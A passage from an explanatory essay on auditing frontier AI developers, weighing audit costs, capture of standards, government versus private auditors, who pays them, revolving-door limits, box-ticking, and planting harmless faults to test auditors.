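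However, the cost of audits is weak evidence for the charge. By Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate, a level 1 audit would cost a company with revenue of $500 million about 0.12 per cent of that revenue, and smaller companies could be exempt. Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary work. The waiting period would also most burden the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

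Leading companies are more likely to capture the system through its standards and the shortage of experts. If they write a standard around the tests they already run, a rival with a different and better method might fail. If only a few organisations can carry out audits, the leading companies could book them months ahead while others wait to release their models. Both problems affect who should run the system, and they would remain even if every frontier developer supported the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic support a broad federal bill, but Congress has not passed it.

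### Who sets the standard and who pays

A government could write the standards itself. Under the voluntary US testing framework, for example, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres such as MITRE's, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, do the assessment. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

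Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. They propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that has supervised American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could expect to carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore have some stake in the proposal, though they are also among the few people who have tried to do such audits.

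Companies usually pay their own auditors, an arrangement that has a poor record when the auditor depends on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples. The problem could easily be worse in frontier AI because there are so few companies. If three auditing firms shared nine developers equally, each developer would provide a third of its auditor's income from this work, and an auditor that gave a developer a bad opinion would risk losing that third.

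At level 2, auditors would therefore need other sources of revenue and a waiting period before taking or after leaving a job at a company they audit. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. For example, every large developer could pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire auditors and assign them to companies. This would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but the auditor would still need the company's help to understand its systems.

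Waiting periods will be hard to enforce in such a small field. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives the incident reports. None of these moves is improper, and the state needs people who understand the technology. If California excluded everyone with a recent connection to a developer, it might struggle to find enough auditors.

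Money and independence will not stop auditors from box-ticking, or checking whatever is easiest to document. A precise standard makes this worse because companies learn exactly what the auditor will ask for, but a vague one leaves more to the auditor's judgement, which a company can dispute. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, keep some of their criteria secret and change the scope when they notice something odd. The researchers cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning of what can happen otherwise, because the regulator had left too much of the checking to the manufacturer, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

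A regulator could also test the auditors by asking a developer to plant a few harmless faults, such as a disabled filter on one platform or a missing approval for one release, without telling the audit team. An auditor who found the missing approval but not the disabled filter would be checking mostly paperwork.
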